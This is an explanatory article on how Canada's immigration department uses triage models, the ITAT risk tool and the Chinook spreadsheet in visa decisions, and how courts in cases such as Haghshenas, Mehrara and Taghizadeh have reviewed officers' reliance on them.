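# Algorithmic triage tools and officer judgment in immigration decisions

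## Visa decisions and how courts review them

Algorithmic triage in immigration is the use of software to sort applications before an official decides them. The software may rank files by complexity or risk, condense each one into a row of data, or offer stock wording for a refusal. Canada and the United Kingdom have both used such tools on visa applications, and both governments have had to defend them in court, though most of the case law is Canadian. Visa law in both countries still gives a human official the power to refuse an application, and much of the litigation therefore depends on the factual question of whether that official made up their own mind.

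### Who decides, and on what question

Someone who wants to visit, study or work in Canada temporarily applies to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), a federal department. An officer, often at an embassy abroad, decides the application. Under section 11 of the *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001), the officer may issue a visa if satisfied, after an examination, that the applicant "is not inadmissible and meets the requirements of this Act". The officer checks admissibility (security, criminality and similar bars to entry) separately from eligibility (the conditions of the particular visa or permit).

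Applicants must show that they will leave Canada when their permitted stay ends, and most of the refusals that reach the courts are based on this eligibility condition. The Federal Court (2023) set out the test for work permits in *Haghshenas*, a case about an Iranian entrepreneur, and visitors and students face the same test. Applicants may hope to settle in Canada one day, provided the officer is satisfied that they would leave on time. But the law presumes that anyone seeking to enter is an immigrant, and the applicant must rebut that presumption.

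So the officer is predicting what a stranger will do based on documents. The officer weighs reasons to return, such as family, work and property at home, against whatever might tempt the person to overstay. The officer also considers whether the trip makes sense, such as why the applicant would take this course at this stage of their career. Sensible people could disagree about many of these files. That is a good reason for judges to give officers some discretion, but it also makes it hard to tell a considered refusal from a reflexive one.

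Farhad Taghizadeh's case, which the Federal Court (2025) decided in May 2025, is a fairly ordinary example. Taghizadeh was a financial manager at a construction company in Sari, Iran, with a master's degree in public management. Seneca College in Toronto had accepted him for a postgraduate certificate in business analytics, and he said a promotion to assistant CEO was waiting for him at home. An officer at the embassy in Ankara refused the study permit in a standard letter, on the grounds that he lacked significant family ties outside Canada and that the purpose of his visit did not fit a temporary stay. In notes in the Global Case Management System (GCMS), IRCC's official file system, the officer added that he was unmarried, had no dependants, had already studied at a higher level, and had a letter from his employer that did not explain why the new job needed a foreign qualification.

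### Judicial review and its remedy

A refused applicant can ask the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the official's decision was lawful, reasonable and fairly made, but does not decide the application again. Under section 72 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, the applicant must first apply for the court's permission, called leave. If a judge grants leave, the hearing normally follows within 30 to 90 days. Section 74 generally allows a further appeal only if the judge certifies "a serious question of general importance". Judges seldom see such a question in a single visa refusal (there was none in *Taghizadeh*), so the law on visa software comes mostly from individual Federal Court judges, each ruling on one file.

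An applicant who wins in court does not usually get a visa as a result. *The Standard of Review* (2019), a plain-language summary by the Supreme Court of Canada's staff, explains that a court should normally send an unreasonable decision back to be reconsidered, and that the second decision may be the same as the first. Courts rarely substitute their own decision, because Parliament gave the choice to the official, not the judge. Taghizadeh won a fresh decision by a different visa officer, without costs, almost sixteen months after the refusal.

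An applicant can challenge a refusal in two main ways, as unreasonable or as procedurally unfair, and the difference matters when software is involved. In a reasonableness challenge, the judge asks whether the officer's reasons justify the result, given the evidence and the law. The judge defers to the officer and must accept a reasonable decision, even if the judge would have decided otherwise. In a procedural fairness challenge, the judge asks whether the process was fair, including whether the applicant knew what they had to prove and had a proper chance to prove it. On this question, the judge does not defer to the officer.

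The duty of fairness is limited in visa cases, although a fairness challenge sounds like the more promising route for someone who objects to a hidden tool. In *Haghshenas* the Federal Court placed the duty at the low end, relying on earlier rulings that foreign nationals have no unqualified right to enter Canada and that a refused applicant can often apply again. Applicants have to put their best case forward at the outset. An officer need not warn them of a coming refusal or give them what the judges call a "running score" of weaknesses. The main exception is that an officer who doubts the credibility, accuracy or genuineness of what an applicant submitted may have to raise the doubt with them.

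Taghizadeh also argued that the officer had secretly disbelieved him and should have given him a chance to respond. Justice Denis Gascon of the Federal Court found no sign of disbelief in the officer's notes. He held that the officer had thought the evidence too weak, which does not require an officer to seek a response. He acknowledged that disbelief and a finding of weak evidence can be hard to tell apart.

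### What reasons have to do

The leading case on reasonableness is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), which concerned citizenship rather than visas. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false names. The Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate after deciding that an exception for the children of foreign government employees applied to him. The Court held that this interpretation was unreasonable, and used the case to restate how judges should review official decisions in general.

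Under *Vavilov*, the judge starts with the official's reasons and tries to follow them from the evidence to the conclusion. A reasonable decision rests on a coherent chain of analysis that the facts and the law support. A decision made on a bad basis is unreasonable even if the outcome is defensible, and the judge may not uphold it by writing better reasons. A department also may not give the applicant reasons that fail to justify the refusal and then rely on internal records the applicant could not see.

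The Supreme Court of Canada also limited how readily courts can fault a decision. The challenger must show that the decision has a flaw, and the flaw must be central to it, since officials do not write like judges and need not answer every argument. Two of the nine judges thought these limits still left courts too much room to replace officials' views with their own.

Visa officers handle so many applications that the Federal Court does not expect extensive reasons from them, and a few lines in GCMS can be enough. The officer must still give the grounds for the decision, however briefly. The Supreme Court warned that reasons that repeat the statutory test and then state a conclusion rarely help a reviewing court, because they leave out the analysis connecting the two.

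The part of *Vavilov* that bears most directly on software explains what reasons are for. In the Court's view, reasons are the main way officials show that they "have actually listened to the parties", and writing them makes officials examine their own thinking and notice gaps. Both points seem right when the official composes the reasons, but they are weaker when the official picks a sentence that somebody else wrote in advance. The sentence may be true of the applicant, but choosing it takes much less thought than writing it, and a judge can learn less from it about what the officer considered.

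### The presumption of consideration

An officer's short reasons leave most of the file unmentioned, but judges presume that the officer reviewed all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. The officer does not have to refer to every document. The Federal Court restated both points in *Haghshenas*. Without this presumption, an applicant could overturn almost any brief refusal by pointing to a bank statement that the notes leave out.

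Under *Cepeda-Gutierrez*, a 1998 Federal Court judgment, an official's general claim to have considered all the evidence is not enough when the reasons omit evidence that appears squarely to contradict the finding. A court may infer error from silence more readily as the unmentioned evidence grows more important, according to a passage of the judgment quoted by the legal-research company Alexi. An officer can leave out a minor reference letter, but it is much riskier to leave out the one fact that undercuts a ground of refusal.

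Taghizadeh won his case this way. His family information form and affidavit both recorded that his parents and two sisters lived in Sari, where he also lived. The officer found that he had no significant family ties outside Canada, without mentioning these relatives. The Minister's lawyer argued that the officer had properly weighed the fact that he was single and had no children. Justice Gascon thought this made the omission worse, if anything, because an unmarried man's significant ties are to his parents and siblings when he has no children. There was also no evidence that he had competing ties to Canada. The judge wrote that the officer could not reasonably have reached the finding "if they had truly engaged with this evidence".

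Because the officer had named family ties as one of only two grounds and claimed to have weighed the factors together, that error was enough to invalidate the whole decision. The judge did not need to rule on the study plan or find out how the mistake happened. The officer may never have opened the family form, or may have read it and thought that parents don't count for much, but the remedy is the same in either case.

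### Fettering and delegation

Two further grounds of review deal more directly with who, or what, did the deciding.

Officials fetter their discretion when they treat a rule, a policy or an outside input as binding. In *Vavilov* the Supreme Court of Canada described this as unreasonable where the law gives an official wide discretion. It also accepted that departments may use checklists and templates to keep decisions consistent, so long as these do not fetter the person deciding. A tool is therefore not unlawful merely because it steers officers towards uniform results. The problem arises when an officer treats its output as binding. For example, if software flags an application because it resembles past problem cases, an officer may take the warning as a reason to look harder, but fetters their discretion by treating it as settling the matter, even if the refusal is in their name. Pre-written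 refusal reasons, such as those in IRCC's Excel-based tool Chinook, could also fetter discretion, though less obviously, if officers came to treat the list as the full set of permitted answers.

Unlawful delegation occurs when the person to whom Parliament gave a power lets someone or something else use it, without legal authority to do so. With software, the clearest case would be a program that in effect refuses the application while the officer clicks to confirm without considering anything. Unlawful delegation overlaps with fettering, but the two can be distinguished because a fettered officer still makes the decision, though with restricted discretion.

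In Canada, the statute limits the delegation argument. Parliament amended the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act in 2015 to confirm that the Minister may use an automated system to make a decision, and that an officer may do so too if the Minister has made the system available. An applicant therefore cannot win merely by showing that automation played a part. It is less clear how much the officer must contribute, because the provision sets no minimum. Section 11 still makes a visa depend on the officer being satisfied, so the 2015 provision can be read as letting officers use a machine while still requiring them to reach their own view. Its wording also supports the reading that an officer may adopt the machine's answer outright.

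A general complaint about technology will fail on any ground an applicant chooses. In *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (2026), Canadian immigration practitioners Sergio Karas and Kimiya Asadi review the Chinook cases and conclude that a challenger must link the tool to a concrete error, such as overlooked evidence, inadequate reasons or an unfair process.

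### The English variant

English judicial review has the same basic purpose but arranges the grounds differently. Since a 1984 House of Lords ruling, judges have usually grouped them as illegality, irrationality and procedural impropriety. Fettering and improper delegation come under illegality. Irrationality is the closest equivalent to Canadian reasonableness, but in its classic form it is harder to establish, because the decision must be one that no sensible decision-maker could have reached. English judges also look for serious errors of logic in how an authority made a decision or designed a policy.

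The Equality Act 2010 gives claimants separate grounds for a challenge. It prohibits public authorities from discriminating on grounds of race, which includes nationality, with exceptions for some immigration functions. It also requires them to have due regard to equality when designing and running policies. A claimant can use these provisions to challenge a whole system without proving what any particular officer was thinking. This was important in the challenge to the Home Office's visa streaming tool, which took nationality into account when it rated applications red, amber or green.

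### The problem of proof

In the Canadian cases, it is hard to avoid asking how the officer reached the decision, but nobody can observe the officer's thinking. The judge sees the application, the refusal letter and the GCMS notes. These documents can look the same whether the officer read the whole file, weighed it and summarized the result in four sentences, or glanced at a row of data and selected four sentences that seemed to fit. Unless something in the file contradicts those sentences, the presumption of consideration leads the court to assume that the officer read and weighed the whole file.

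Under the *Cepeda-Gutierrez* rule, courts catch some of the second kind by checking whether the reasons fit the evidence, but that is only a proxy for whether the officer thought about the case. An officer who barely looked at the file may choose stock wording that happens to suit the applicant, and the refusal will stand. A court may also set aside a refusal by a conscientious officer who read about the parents in Sari but discounted them for a reason not recorded in the notes. Without software this weakness was tolerable, because an officer who wrote even a short note about an applicant had presumably looked at something first. That assumption is less safe when a tool supplies both the summary and the sentence, and how much less depends on what the tool shows the officer and what it leaves out.

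## What Canada's tools do to an application before an officer decides

IRCC runs three kinds of software on applications to visit, study or work in Canada, and writers often confuse them. Triage models sort the applications, and for some visas they also approve eligibility in routine cases. The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool (ITAT) searches past files for patterns linked to fraud and other problems. Chinook copies information from GCMS into a spreadsheet and offers wording for refusals. Only the triage models can settle any part of an application, and only in the applicant's favour, but all three kinds of software can affect what the officer reads and how closely.

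Fatemah Mehrara's case helps to distinguish the tools. Mehrara, a 38-year-old from Iran with a background in chemical engineering, applied for a study permit to take a master's degree in global management at Royal Roads University. Her son applied for a visitor visa to accompany her. An officer refused both applications. In the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Justice Michael Battista quoted this line from the GCMS notes: "File processed with the assistance of Chinook 3+". He did not describe how software had sorted the two files before that, so we have to rely on IRCC's general account of how it handles each kind of application for those earlier steps.

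### Sorting the file

For a new study permit application like Mehrara's, the triage software only sorts. In June 2026, IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, a public list of the department's tools, described study permit triage as a way of assigning files to officers, using rules that officers had written.

According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the software assesses what expertise a file needs, puts it in a bin with similar files, and adds short notes, called annotations, from information in GCMS. IRCC then assigns files from the bins to officers with suitable experience, who may work far from where the applicant lives. IRCC's example of a less complex file is an applicant under 21 who has sent every required document and has nothing adverse on record. Mehrara doesn't fit that description, but outsiders cannot tell which bin her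 file went into, because IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud.

At this stage the software has helped determine who will read the application, but not whether it should be approved. The officer sees the file and its annotations, which might record that the applicant is a minor or has another application open. The risk to the officer's judgment seems fairly mild here, but an officer who receives only complex files may start to expect trouble, and may read a sound study plan less generously than they would if the files were mixed.

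### Approving eligibility without an officer

The software can do more with visitor visa applications, such as the one from Mehrara's son. IRCC began using triage models in 2018 for online visitor visa applications from China and India, which arrive in large numbers. In January 2022 it updated those two models and added a third for every other country. By then it had used triage models on more than a million applications, according to an IRCC news release (2022).

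The fullest account of the first two models comes from Lucia Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, who interviewed public servants. Each application first goes through rules that experienced officers wrote to pick out files needing full human review. Signs of criminality can trigger a review, and so can the need for an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. The remaining files go through rules that a machine-learning algorithm produced, which place them in three tiers:

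- In Tier 1, the simplest, the model approves eligibility without any officer looking at it. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision.
- In Tiers 2 and 3, which hold files of medium and high complexity, the model approves nothing. An officer assesses both eligibility and admissibility.

IRCC's data team trained hundreds of candidate models on applications that officers had approved between 2015 and 2017 to get the machine-learned rules, and chose a model whose rules people can read and check. One example IRCC gives of a routine applicant is someone it has approved to visit Canada in the past ten years. Rules learned from old approvals will tend to preserve the approving officers' habits, including any bad habits.

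When an officer opens a Tier 1 file, eligibility is already largely settled. Nalbandian found that officers were instructed not to revisit it unless something relevant came up while they checked admissibility or the passport. IRCC emphasizes that officers can overturn the model's approval, but an officer who has been told not to revisit eligibility is unlikely to examine it closely. The person who made these eligibility decisions is a Director General, who approved the officer-written rules in advance and never saw the individual applicants. Few decisions in the system involve less genuine consideration, but an applicant who benefits has no reason to challenge the decision in court.

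IRCC checked the model by sending 10% of Tier 1 files each day to officers who did not know that the model had approved them. Up to February 2020, the officers agreed with the model 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the model seldom approves someone an officer would have refused, but it is not evidence about Tiers 2 and 3, where the model makes no decision to compare with an officer's.

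IRCC also claims that its analytics allow routine files to be assessed 87% faster. The January 2022 release applies this figure to routine files in general, but IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee four months later, limits it to the eligibility assessment. The model does that assessment itself in Tier 1, so a large saving is unsurprising. The figure leaves out the admissibility check, the final decision and all the harder files. IRCC doesn't say how long the assessment took before, so readers can't convert the percentage into minutes.

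The models cannot refuse anyone, so they can affect a refused applicant such as Mehrara's son only indirectly, for example through what the officer infers from the lack of an automatic approval. IRCC seems aware of this. Its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the immigration minister, says the department trains officers to understand that the lack of an automatic approval is not a reason to refuse an application. It also says that officers approve most of the non-routine applications for visitor records, which let people already in Canada stay longer.

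The other way is through the notes that come with the file. In an October 2022 notice about the visitor record model, IRCC (2022) explained that the tool gives officers case notes summarizing basic information about the application. A summary reduces the searching officers have to do, but it also leaves things out, and an officer in a hurry may not look for them.

### Which applications get automatic approval

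The newest model that IRCC has disclosed is for students already in Canada who want to extend their study permits. IRCC published the model's impact assessment on November 12, 2025, and Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) quotes it at length. The model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions leading to a result. IRCC trained it only on data from 2024 onwards because it had made large changes to the student program in December 2023 and January 2024. IRCC plans to run every extension application through the model, which would approve eligibility in routine cases and leave admissibility and the final decision to an officer.

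Officers do not see the rules or the model's analysis. IRCC hopes this will stop them from trusting the software too readily. It might help, but an officer who receives a file with eligibility already approved still knows the result and has less information with which to question it.

IRCC updated the model's entry on the Open Government Portal in March 2026, but neither the minister's briefing from February 2026 nor the list of tools from June mentions the model, so it is unclear whether IRCC has started using it. The two documents don't mention a later eligibility model either. The briefing describes two newer tools, a voluntary service that suggests where newcomers might settle and a chatbot for staff, but IRCC says that neither decides applications.

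The table sets out how far the software can go with the main types of temporary application.

| Application | What the software can settle | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa, from abroad | Eligibility, in routine cases | Officers and machine learning |
| Visitor record, in Canada | Eligibility, in routine cases | Officers and machine learning |
| Work permit extension or post-graduation work permit | Eligibility, in routine cases | Officers |
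| International Experience Canada work permit | Eligibility, in routine cases | Officers |
| Electronic travel authorization | Eligibility, admissibility and final approval, in some cases | Officers |
| New study permit | Nothing (sorting only) | Officers |
| Study permit extension (disclosed 2025, use unclear) | Eligibility, in routine cases | Decision tree trained on recent data |

How much of a decision is automated depends little on how advanced the software is. Software can approve an electronic travel authorization, which some visitors need instead of a visa, without an officer, using rules that people wrote by hand.

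### Scanning for risk

IRCC launched ITAT in 2023, after pilots in 2020 and 2021. The tool looks for recurring combinations of data in old files where officers confirmed that someone had tried to misuse the system, for example by sending forged documents. It then scans new temporary residence applications for the same combinations. IRCC's *Tools that protect the security of our immigration system* explains that the results go to risk assessment units, whose staff decide whether to make further checks, such as asking the issuer of a document whether it is authentic.

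The officer deciding the application sees what those checks found but, according to IRCC, does not see ITAT's own output. IRCC also says that a unit might have made the same checks without the tool. This separation protects the officer's judgment quite well, because officers can't defer to a warning they never received. ITAT can still influence the officer through the checks, though. If a college confirms that an acceptance letter is genuine, the officer has learned something in the applicant's favour, but may also wonder why a colleague thought the letter was worth checking.

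ITAT can learn only from misuse that officers found. If officers used to check applicants from one region more often than others, they would have found more fraud there, and the resulting patterns would direct more checks to the same region. IRCC had Statistics Canada review the design independently and says that it monitors the tool for bias.

William Tao, an immigration lawyer who gave evidence for Mehrara, described a wider set of past outcomes behind the patterns than IRCC does, including criminality and potential refugee claims as well as fraud. Claiming asylum is lawful, so a pattern that predicts asylum claims would pick out people who have not deceived anyone.

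An earlier project would have brought this kind of information closer to the officer. IRCC's *Model Privacy Assessment* (2021), an internal document, covers a study permit pilot called Lighthouse, which aimed to help officials identify organized fraud and other risk patterns. Its possible users included front-line decision-makers. Lighthouse may have been ITAT's second pilot, but this is only a guess based on the date.

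Risk indicators are a separate feature, and they do reach the deciding officer. An indicator is a warning inside Chinook that an application matches a trend IRCC has noticed or has some other feature of concern. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for the House of Commons immigration committee, stresses that experienced officers, not Chinook, create the indicators. Officers can also enter keywords for favourable reasons, such as a wedding or conference that calls for a quick decision. IRCC does not publish the keywords or keep overall statistics on their use. If a file processed in Chinook has no indicator, "N/A" appears in GCMS, as it did for Mehrara.

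ITAT and Chinook may still be connected. Justice Battista, drawing on the evidence in *Mehrara*, wrote that IRCC can adopt a risk indicator after ITAT has identified the trend. He also noted evidence of a firewall and an anti-bias process between ITAT's findings and the indicators in Chinook. IRCC says that ITAT does not automatically put red flags on clients' files or send its outputs directly to deciding officers. These accounts are consistent if a person has to approve each indicator first, but a pattern found by machine learning could then still reach the officer as a warning.

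A risk warning can probably narrow an officer's judgment more than anything else the software shows them, because they learn that something may be wrong before they have read the applicant's own explanation.

### Reading the application in Chinook

IRCC staff built Chinook because GCMS was slow. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, officers had to move between many GCMS screens to review one application, and each screen took time to load, especially on poor internet connections. Drawing on court records, the journalist Anita Balakrishnan (2021) reported in *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* that a team of immigration officers and in-house technical staff wrote Chinook in Microsoft Excel, at first without oversight from lawyers. They faced a surge of work, as study permit applications from abroad had risen 222% between 2011 and 2019.

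The first version of Chinook came into use in March 2018. IRCC says the tool has raised the number of applications an office can process by up to 35%, although a sample study in December 2020 found gains of 18 to 30%. Officers can choose whether to use it for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. In IRCC's *Inquiry of Ministry* (2022), a written answer to a member of Parliament, the department said it could not provide separate counts of the applications officers had processed with and without Chinook.

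Chinook has separate modules for different stages of the work, including assigning files and managing indicators. In *Mehrara*, the officer reviewed the application in Module 3, which arranges information from GCMS in columns, including each applicant's age, gender, marital status, citizenship and purpose of visit. One sheet can display up to 1,000 applicants, according to *Chinook*, a note on the tool by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. This limit doesn't measure how many applications an officer considers together.

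The order of the rows could matter, since an officer may read the twentieth similar file differently from the first. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), another committee briefing, explains that Chinook sorts applications by their status in GCMS, not by keywords. By that account, the sorting itself does not rank people by risk. But *Chinook*, lawyer Steven Meurrens's account based partly on an IRCC affidavit, notes that officers can use indicators and word flags to identify files of concern or priority in the queue.

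The bigger problem is that the columns leave out an applicant's reasons. A row could show Mehrara's age and marital status, but those fields would not explain why someone who ran a workshop wanted to go back to university. Her study plan explained that the pandemic had halted her company and that she wanted management skills so that she could run a new one. The officer wrote that it was unclear why she would study while self-employed with a business to maintain. One would expect this mistake from an officer who had read the row and not the plan, but an officer could also make it in GCMS with the plan open, and the judge did not find that Chinook had caused it.

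Balakrishnan reports that program assistants sometimes read part of an application first and summarize the applicant's finances and travel history in the Chinook spreadsheet for the officer to consult. Andie Daponte, an IRCC director who helped create Chinook, testified in a case called *Ocran* that the officer must still review everything and make sure they agree with the assistant's notes. Chinook does not track whether the officer goes back to the files in GCMS.

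When officers open Chinook, IRCC warns them in a message that the tool "does not replace reviewing documents", according to the affidavit that Meurrens quotes. The warning is clear, but the spreadsheet makes it easier to ignore when an officer is under pressure to get through a long list.

### Choosing the words of a refusal

After reviewing the application, an officer records the decision in Module 4. If the officer decides to refuse, a window called the notes generator opens with a multiple-choice list of reasons. The officer selects the ones that apply, and the generator supplies text that the officer can use, edit or ignore. The opening message tells officers to write an individual note if the stock wording does not reflect their reasons. Chinook then exports the decision and the reasons to GCMS, where they become the official record.

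In this sequence the officer chooses to refuse before the wording appears, so IRCC can fairly say that Chinook does not recommend refusals. The generator can still influence the reasons. Using a listed ground takes a few clicks, while an unusual one has to be typed, so officers have an incentive to fit the applicant to the list. Officers must explain refusals but not approvals, and stock wording removes much of the extra work that refusing used to involve. It also removes much of the self-check that writing reasons is meant to provide under *Vavilov*, especially as the officer picks the wording after making the decision.

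### What remains afterwards

While reviewing files, an officer can type working notes into one column of the spreadsheet. A user manual compares them to a "post-it note", meaning a reminder about something the application needs. The notes might be trivial, but they could also be the only record of what the officer noticed and when. Officers copy their reasons and any risk indicators into GCMS, but not the working notes.

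IRCC instructs officers to delete the spreadsheets every day. Daponte cited privacy, and said IRCC would have to redact each spreadsheet heavily before releasing it because it holds many people's data. These are real difficulties, although IRCC could presumably save one applicant's row without the others. Justice Battista accepted that nobody needed the deleted material to decide Mehrara's case, but doubted that daily deletion was best practice.

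According to the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA), IRCC originally planned a quality-control module for Chinook but never implemented it. Daponte testified that no oversight function ensures that managers review how an officer reached a decision in the tool. GCMS keeps the officer's conclusion and stated grounds, but it doesn't show which columns the officer had on screen, what an assistant had typed in them, or whether the officer opened the study plan.

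### Is Chinook artificial intelligence?

IRCC has long denied that Chinook uses AI, and the evidence supports the denial. IRCC staff built the tool with ordinary Excel programming, and the Federal Court in *Mehrara* found that it was essentially a system for managing information. The denial is also easier to believe because IRCC openly describes other tools as using AI. Its *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question from December of that year, marks both the visitor visa triage model and ITAT as using AI, and ITAT's entry on the Open Government Portal calls it "AI-powered".

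Others have described Chinook as AI. Jona Zyfi, a University of Toronto researcher, called it "DEFINITELY AI" in slides and objected that it reverses the decision-making process. In committee testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness asked the government to stop using Chinook until it understood the algorithms behind the artificial intelligence. In a 2024 briefing, IRCC complained that several Federal Court decisions had linked Chinook to AI.

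The way IRCC has set up its tools helps explain the confusion. Its analytics systems run independently of Chinook, as the department says, but Chinook displays the annotations they produce and may display risk indicators that began as ITAT patterns. An officer can therefore read machine learning output on a Chinook screen, even though the spreadsheet itself contains no machine learning.

What Chinook is called matters less than either side tends to assume. Karas and Asadi prefer to call it an automated decision support tool, which seems about right. Bellissimo Law Group (2026), an immigration law firm, argues that indicators, summaries and refusal templates can shape how a decision is reached even when a human signs it. Another witness, whose committee testimony is also on openparliament.ca, described Chinook as "basically an Excel spreadsheet" but still worried about it, suspecting that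 it let officers process applications in bulk without reading each one in full, which they could do with or without AI.

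## The officer's name on the decision: the Haghshenas ruling

In March 2023, Justice Henry Brown of Canada's Federal Court upheld a work permit refusal that AI had helped with. He held in *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023) that the use of AI did not matter, because an officer had made the decision and it was fair and reasonable. According to *Aye-Aye to AI*, a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, this was the first reported Canadian ruling on the use of AI to assist administrative decisions. The ruling was later influential, although Justice Brown had very little evidence about the software.

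### The elevator business

Majid Haghshenas, a 33-year-old Iranian, wanted to start a business in British Columbia installing and servicing elevators and escalators. In October 2021 he applied for a work permit under the C11 category for entrepreneurs and self-employed people. C11 applicants are exempt from the usual labour market assessment, but they must show that their work would bring a significant benefit to Canada and satisfy an officer that they will leave on time. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused the application on March 18, 2022. The refusal letter gave the purpose of his visit as the only ground.

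The officer's GCMS notes were more specific. Haghshenas planned to hire one mechanic and one engineer, and the officer thought the engineer's salary was below the provincial average. His business plan forecast profits of more than $540,000 in the first year, with no evidence of potential clients or contracts. He had budgeted for an office but not for the warehouse space the officer thought an elevator company would need. He had not shown that the company had completed its registration as a licensed contractor. The officer concluded that the plan did not represent a significant benefit to Canada, then wrote, in one sentence about "weighing the factors", that they were not satisfied Haghshenas would leave.

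A weak business plan doesn't obviously make someone likely to overstay. Haghshenas pointed out that his wife and children were not coming with him, and that he had returned to Iran after trips to France, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey. The officer mentioned none of this in the notes. Justice Brown answered that the officer "is deemed to have considered all the evidence", and declined to reweigh it. Taghizadeh, the financial manager from Sari, won on a similar omission two years later, but the officer in his case had named family ties as a ground of refusal. Haghshenas's officer had not, so the presumption that the officer had considered all the evidence was enough to excuse the omission.

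Justice Brown heard the case by video on March 28, 2023, and ruled three days later. Most of the judgment applies settled law, which a judge can do quickly, but the AI question was new. In *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, Toronto lawyer Pushkar Prehar notes that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works. Prehar believes the government picked *Haghshenas* as a test case, after settling many earlier Chinook challenges before a judge could hear them. If so, it chose well, because the officer's notes were detailed enough for the government to defend the decision without discussing the software.

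### Two arguments about AI

Haghshenas's lawyer, Afshin Yazdani, used AI to attack both the fairness of the process and the reasonableness of the result.

On fairness, Haghshenas complained that IRCC had taken nearly five months and had then decided with the assistance of AI "generated by Microsoft", meaning Chinook. Justice Brown of the Federal Court found that neither the delay nor the AI was relevant to the duty of fairness (paragraphs 22 to 24). The evidence, he wrote, was that "the Decision was made by a Visa Officer and not by software". He agreed that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence", but thought the refusal should stand or fall on whether it was reasonable in light of the record, whether or not anyone had used AI. To hold otherwise, he added, "would elevate process over substance".

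On reasonableness, Yazdani questioned Chinook's reliability. He argued that no decision made with it could be reasonable until someone had explained to all stakeholders how machine learning had replaced human input and how it affected outcomes. Justice Brown replied at paragraph 28 that he had already dealt with this argument under fairness. He found AI irrelevant because an officer had made the decision, and because judicial review is about whether the decision was fair and reasonable.

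Justice Brown's reasoning is a little circular. He answered the fairness argument by saying that what matters is reasonableness, then answered the reasonableness argument by referring back to his answer on fairness. He never separately considered whether relying on a tool could make the process unfair. He might well have reached the same result if he had, since the duty of fairness in work permit cases is low and Yazdani had no evidence of what the tool had done. The reasonableness argument was also too broad. A judge reviewing one refusal can ask the officer to justify it, but it would be odd to hold every Chinook-assisted decision unreasonable until the department had explained the software to the public.

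Yazdani also argued that the officer had made only a "perfunctory assessment" of the case, which was the closest he came to saying that the officer had not genuinely considered it. Justice Brown treated this argument as a request to reweigh the evidence and rejected it. Yazdani had encouraged that reading by giving his own view of the evidence alongside the complaint, but asking whether an officer looked at the evidence is different from asking a judge to draw another conclusion from it.

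### What counted as evidence

The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision. Its evidence seems to have been the decision itself, a refusal issued by an officer with notes that begin "I have reviewed the application." The court did not cite an affidavit from the officer or any technical description of Chinook. A refusal and notes like these show that an officer took responsibility for the decision, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the thinking the officer did. Haghshenas had the burden of proof, however, and offered nothing to contradict them.

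The content of the notes is better evidence of who decided than the officer's own statement of having reviewed the file. Chinook's columns would not normally show that a business plan includes office rent but leaves out a warehouse. Someone had evidently read the plan, probably the officer, although assistants in some offices summarize parts of an application first. Justice Brown used these details only to decide whether the refusal was reasonable, but they also support his finding about who made the decision.

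Some of the wording around those details looks standard. Four days earlier, an officer had refused another of Yazdani's clients, Afzal Raja, in notes with the same opening phrase about "intended employment" and almost the same two closing sentences. Haghshenas's notes also have a stray full stop after "Weighing the factors in this application", as do the notes from Mehrara's case, which record the use of Chinook. This suggests that the officer added specific findings about the elevator business to standard text, perhaps from Chinook's notes generator, though officers could also have copied the text from somewhere else.

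The leading ruling on Chinook comes from a case in which nobody proved that the officer had used it. William Tao's *Fair Process* (2025), a master's thesis on automated decisions in Canadian immigration, cites Haghshenas's court filings to show that the refusal did not disclose any use of the tool.

Justice Brown nevertheless accepted that AI had assembled some of the input. This may be because the government's written arguments, as Prehar notes, did not rebut Haghshenas's claims about the software. IRCC denies that Chinook uses AI. In HR Insider's *Is A Decision-Maker’s Use Of AI Unfair?*, the lawyer Marco Falco describes this discrepancy as apparent confusion between the courts and the government about whether AI contributes to these decisions.

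The mistake, if it was one, did not help Haghshenas, because the judge assumed in his favour that AI had played a part and still ruled against him. But it may have helped the government. Although the dispute was probably about a spreadsheet, the judge stated in general terms that the use of AI is irrelevant, and government lawyers could cite that statement in a case about a machine-learning model that does sort or assess applications. Fasken predicted that the ruling might encourage officials to use more AI. *Haghshenas* is weak authority for doing so, since the judge had no evidence about what any AI system had contributed.

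### Process over substance

Good arguments support Justice Brown's remark about process and substance. If the officer's reasons justify the refusal, as *Vavilov* requires, setting it aside because the officer read the facts in a spreadsheet does little for the applicant, since a second officer could refuse again on the same grounds. Officials have always had help from assistants, checklists and templates, and judges don't usually ask who drafted which sentence.

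Administrative law scholar Paul Daly gives a further reason, deliberative secrecy, in *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post about *Mehrara* on the blog Administrative Law Matters. This rule of Canadian law generally protects officials' internal deliberations from the courts unless there is some reason to suspect that the deliberations were unlawful. Without this rule, every disappointed applicant could demand to know what the official had been thinking. Daly concludes that judicial review is a poor way to find out how governments use technology, and that critics would do better with access-to-information requests and changes to the statute.

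However, some facts about process are legally decisive, because a court can set aside a well-reasoned decision if the official reached it unfairly. Justice Brown made his remark in the part of the judgment about fairness, where the complaint is about the process itself.

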